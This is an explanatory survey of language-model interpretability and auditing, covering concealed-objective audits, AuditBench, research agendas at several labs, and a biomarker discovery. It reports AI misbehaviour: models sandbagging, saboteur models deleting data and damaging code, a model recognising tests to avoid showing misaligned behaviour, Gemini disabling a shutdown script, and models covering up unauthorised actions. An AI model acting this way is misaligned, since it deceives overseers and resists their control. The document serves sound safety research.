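In the auditing game, the agents with an NLA and no training data failed at least 85% of the time, even though the model did have a concealed objective. Suppose half of all models had such an objective, and an audit found it 15% of the time and never raised a false alarm. One clean audit would lower the probability of a concealed objective only from 50% to 46%. A tool can therefore be good at raising suspicions even if a clean audit with it provides almost no reassurance.

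An NLA's explanations also leave out 20–40% of the variance in the activations, and the missing part could matter. A model with a backdoor may be unable to describe its trigger even if other methods can detect it. Covering a whole conversation takes a lot of compute because the NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to apply the NLA to every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens.

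Tests of a model's inputs and outputs can miss abilities the model still has. *AuditBench* cites an auditing game in which access to inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests of their abilities. Shone and Dunlap found a similar problem with "unlearning", which is supposed to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. They examined models that had become worse at answering questions about cyberattacks. Most of the unlearning methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, so a low score on the questions would give false reassurance.

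Researchers can at least measure how often an audit misses a problem. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built *AuditBench* from 56 language models with different hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to someone. Asking the models directly doesn't reveal these behaviours, but an automated auditor can try to find them with different sets of tools. The Marks experiment had only one such model. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) provides a public version of it.

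Anthropic has also tested its own auditing process on three models trained to sabotage the company by deleting data, damaging code or giving unhelpful answers. The models did this during internal use but generally not elsewhere. The auditors were not told which models were saboteurs. Anthropic calls these saboteurs "overt" because it did not train them to avoid detection, so catching all three would be only weak evidence that auditors could catch a model that hides its sabotage.

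These tests measure how well auditors find problems deliberately planted in a model. The miss rate may be quite different for problems that arise by accident in training. To rule out a behaviour altogether, auditors would need a description that covers every relevant input. The proofs for the networks that find the largest number do this, but no such proof exists for a deployed language model.

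## What research groups now aim to describe, and why

Auditors have traced several problems in language models to their causes without knowing most of what the models compute. But no audit has shown that a deployed model is free of hidden behaviour. Research groups disagree about how to respond. Google DeepMind and Anthropic now mostly look for partial descriptions that help with particular safety problems. ARC and Goodfire want far more complete explanations, though the kinds they want are very different from each other.

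### Google DeepMind: judge a description by what it helps with

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The reconstructions kept improving, but according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team couldn't tell what lower reconstruction error meant for the features' usefulness. It learned more by testing SAEs on tasks with a definite result, such as detecting harmful prompts, where linear probes did better.

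The team now starts from a safety goal and chooses a "proxy task" that researchers can test on today's models. Success on the task would convince them that they had got closer to the goal. The task can be a test of understanding, such as finding the smallest change to a prompt that stops a model from deceiving someone. Researchers try the simplest methods first. They can also explore without a task, but the team suggests stopping after about two weeks to look for one.

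The DeepMind team's main example comes from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction representing "this is a test" from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAE features did no better. If the direction also contained something related to misbehaviour, subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. The DeepMind team doubts that this happened but says researchers have to check for it.

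In another case, the team read the model's written reasoning instead of examining its activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. Its reasoning showed that it was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. Once the prompt stated that the shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

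The team doesn't rule out complete reverse engineering, but regards it as one bet among several. It thinks that networks have some legible structure, which contains the main factors behind their behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also affect performance. Researchers have succeeded by studying the legible part, and the team is content to ignore the tail or put a limit on its effects. Ignoring the tail is often acceptable when explaining why a model did something, but showing that a model will never do something requires a limit, and the limits that researchers have proved so far are loose even for tiny networks.

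One commenter objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have achieved less if they had considered only plans that might work within ten years. The team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but its members disagree about how many. It also thinks that researchers already do too much basic science, because many of them enjoy it most. This may be true, but it doesn't help anyone judge unfinished work such as ARC's account of five neurons in the 432-parameter *AlgZoo* network. That account has not yet produced an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy, and nobody knows whether it is a dead end or part of a solution.

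### Anthropic: what a model is "thinking"

Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on splitting models into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team's priorities have shifted substantially over the past year. It now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing model cognition at different levels of abstraction.

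One reason is that a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what it does. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this trend continues, the method that worked for Gemini's shutdown problem will work less often, and investigators will have to rely more on activations.

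Another reason is that Claude and other models have misbehaved outside the laboratory, attacking people and computer systems and trying to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Lindsey writes that investigations of such incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. A description for this purpose has to be accurate about one run of the model, but doesn't have to cover every possible input.

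Jack Lindsey leads Anthropic's "Model Psych" team. According to *Jack Lindsey*, a profile published by the research mentoring programme MATS, the team studies the internal basis of introspection, personas, emotion and a model's awareness of its situation. An example of a description at this level is "The model represents this conversation as a test". This still describes what the model represents, but much more coarsely than a list of neurons would, and it might predict the model's behaviour in many conversations.

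People can easily infer too much from coarse descriptions like this. A direction that makes a model write angrily doesn't necessarily do everything that anger does in a person. Researchers therefore have to test each prediction separately, such as whether the same direction also makes the model take more risks.

### ARC: explanations that people need not read

Paul Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026 to lead its search for complete mechanistic explanations. ARC wants to explain why a model behaves well during training, use the explanation to predict how it will behave elsewhere, and then train the model against that prediction. For example, a model that tells the truth only when it detects that it is in training would give the same answers there as an honest model. But a full explanation of why those answers are true would have to include the detection step, which would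 reveal that the model may lie after training.

The plan depends on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. People have almost always found the reason for surprising results, such as the balls in a simulated game of billiards gathering on one side of the table, or a search method solving 99% of problems when a rough calculation predicted 1%. Language models are an exception so far. Nobody can derive from GPT-5.6's weights how often it solves a certain kind of maths problem, though the rate is easy to measure. Christiano believes that such models differ from other computations only in complexity.

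ARC's second bet is that explaining a behaviour isn't much harder than finding it. Training finds complicated behaviours by adjusting weights in many small steps, and ARC hopes to find the explanations in a similar way, which is why ARC doesn't mind whether people can read them. Christiano gives the second bet less than even odds, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its work obsolete.

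Christiano still considers this worthwhile, because there may be a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods fail before AI is broadly superhuman, and many of them could fail together. For example, if capable models learn to game their training however developers set it up, no method that only adjusts the training will help.

ARC's plan is the kind of long-term bet that Google DeepMind's team distrusts, but it can be tested by measuring its methods against sampling. Christiano thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a good chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

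### Goodfire and OpenAI: the network's own parts

Cammarata contrasts two ways of doing interpretability. Researchers can study a network's neurons and circuits directly, using AI agents to run many experiments that test explanations. Or they can assume a list of hidden features and train a second model to extract them. Most of the field chose the second way because of superposition.

Cammarata argues against superposition partly on the basis of a well-known circuit in InceptionV1, in which a car feature seemed to spread across unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata and Chris Olah had assumed that later neurons could recover the car feature from these dog neurons, but Cammarata now reports that no later neuron does so.

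Goodfire wants to use this kind of research to change how people build models. Its *On optimism for interpretability* proposes checking models for scheming and comparing them before and after a change, much as programmers compare two versions of a file. OpenAI has discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This commercial interest isn't evidence that neurons are the right units.

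OpenAI researchers have tried to make networks easier to explain by training them differently. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained transformers in which the vast majority of weights are zero, leaving few connections to explain. They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do a given task to a given standard, both in a sparse model and in an ordinary one that predicts text equally well. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller.

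*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a reply to those who have given up on full understanding, cites this result as progress towards simple circuits that are also faithful. It argues that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to find out what is really going on in a model. Google DeepMind's team acknowledges some progress on models designed to be interpretable, but sees no sign that the techniques will become efficient enough to use on the most capable ones. The experiment shows that a network can do these tasks with small circuits, but ordinary models may not contain circuits as small.

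### The case against looking for mechanisms

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that researchers should assume this kind of work will fail. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. The article is partly a response to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had argued that looking inside models might let developers block all jailbreaks systematically instead of finding them one at a time.

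Their main argument is that an explanation short enough for a person to keep in mind would have to be about a billion times shorter than an advanced model's weights. The weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. If that much compression were possible, they say, a far smaller model could probably do the same job. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists forecast from large-scale patterns without tracing every molecule.

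They also argue that a shorter description leaves out rare cases, where many of the risks are, and they think the field has a poor record. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that seem to matter most to a classifier, barely changed when researchers replaced some of the classifier's layers with random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different collection of text. Google DeepMind spent months finding a circuit in its Chinchilla model, but the circuit worked less well when the format of the questions changed slightly.

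A short account of how a model works does not have to replace the model, which weakens the argument about length. One paragraph can explain how the fact-storing MLPs built at Stanford find the right entry, but the networks still have to contain all the facts. Much of a language model's size may be due to stored facts of this kind. An explanation also doesn't have to be short enough for one person to remember. ARC accepts explanations as large as the network, and programmers maintain software that none of them could remember in full.

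The argument about rare cases is much stronger, but it also applies to representation engineering, the alternative that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend. Researchers in this field study patterns of activity across many neurons and use them to make a model more honest, for example, or harder to attack. They usually find these patterns with a set of examples, which may not include a rare danger. Proofs and ARC's estimates are attempts to cover such cases, but neither can yet do so for a whole language model.

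The article says that Google DeepMind deprioritised mechanistic interpretability in March 2025, but the team reported deprioritising only its research on SAEs. The article's verdict that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" is also out of date, since Anthropic has used interpretability to trace Claude's unexpected replies in Russian to faulty training examples. The sceptics still deserve some credit, because the tool behind this discovery describes whole activation vectors, which is closer to what they recommended than to a diagram of neurons.

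The two approaches can also overlap. In a comment on the article, a reader described a study of a small Llama model trained further on Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*. Removing 13 of the 15 features that this training had introduced in one layer barely changed the model's predictions. But when the researchers grouped features that tend to be active together, three of the five groups had two to seven times as much effect as the best single feature. This is only a brief report, but it suggests that researchers can build a higher-level description from small parts.

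### What scientists want from an explanation

Some researchers want to understand networks even where no safety decision depends on it, so they need other standards. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi take theirs from four traditions in the philosophy of science:

- The Bayesian tradition favours explanations that are plausible to begin with and that make the observations probable.
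- The philosopher Thomas Kuhn listed accuracy, consistency, simplicity, scope and fruitfulness. An explanation with wide scope unifies facts that seemed separate, and a fruitful one leads to new findings.
- The physicist David Deutsch wants explanations that are hard to vary, so that changing a detail would spoil the fit.
- The nomological tradition looks for explanations that follow from general laws.

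An explanation can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another. The wave account of modular addition was fruitful because it let researchers watch the algorithm form long before the network's accuracy rose. Many explanations of the XOR network are accurate but easy to vary, since moving one threshold turns "not both" into "neither" and the resulting explanation still fits. The claim that clocks and pizzas are one abstract algorithm unifies more networks but leaves out how each makes its mistakes.

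Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend defining simplicity more clearly and looking for unifying explanations and universal principles. Simplicity is difficult to define, as surprise accounting showed with a single OR gate. An auditor may not need unifying explanations or universal principles. The faulty training examples explained why Claude replied in Russian, whether or not any other model has the same problem.

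Alexander Ku and colleagues argue in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that cognitive science already has methods suited to each of Marr's levels. At the computational level, researchers ask what problem the model was trained to solve. A model that learned to predict text should do better when the right answer is a likely string of words, even in a task such as decoding a cipher, where likelihood shouldn't matter. At the level of representation and algorithm, researchers can ask the model how similar things are, as psychologists ask people, and infer from its answers how it represents them. At the implementation level, they can record and ablate the model's neurons, much as neuroscientists do in brains.

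Behavioural methods also work on models whose weights are secret. But a model's outputs can be consistent with several algorithms, as they were for the clock and pizza networks, and researchers then have to examine the activations to tell which one the model uses.

### Learning about the world from a model

A model may also have learned something about the world that people don't yet know. In January 2026, Goodfire and the biotechnology company Prima Mente reported a new class of biomarkers, or measurable signs of disease, for Alzheimer's. Prima Mente's model Pleiades can detect the disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. Goodfire found that the model's predictions depended especially on the lengths of the fragments. A much simpler classifier that used fragment lengths also worked on samples from a separate group of people.

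This discovery needed a feature-level description, though a very incomplete one was enough. A table of the model's predictions would have given a diagnosis for each sample without suggesting what to measure. An algorithmic description would have shown how Pleiades combines fragment lengths with everything else, but doctors can measure the lengths without knowing that.

It also changes what researchers have to verify. If Goodfire had misunderstood Pleiades but fragment length still predicted Alzheimer's in new patients, the biomarker would be just as useful. But even a perfectly faithful description of the model could lead to a false discovery. The way a laboratory handles blood can affect the lengths of its DNA fragments, so if patients' samples were treated differently from those of healthy people, a model could learn to detect the treatment instead of the disease. Researchers could rule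 this out by testing new samples from both groups that were handled in the same way, but not by testing the model's activations.
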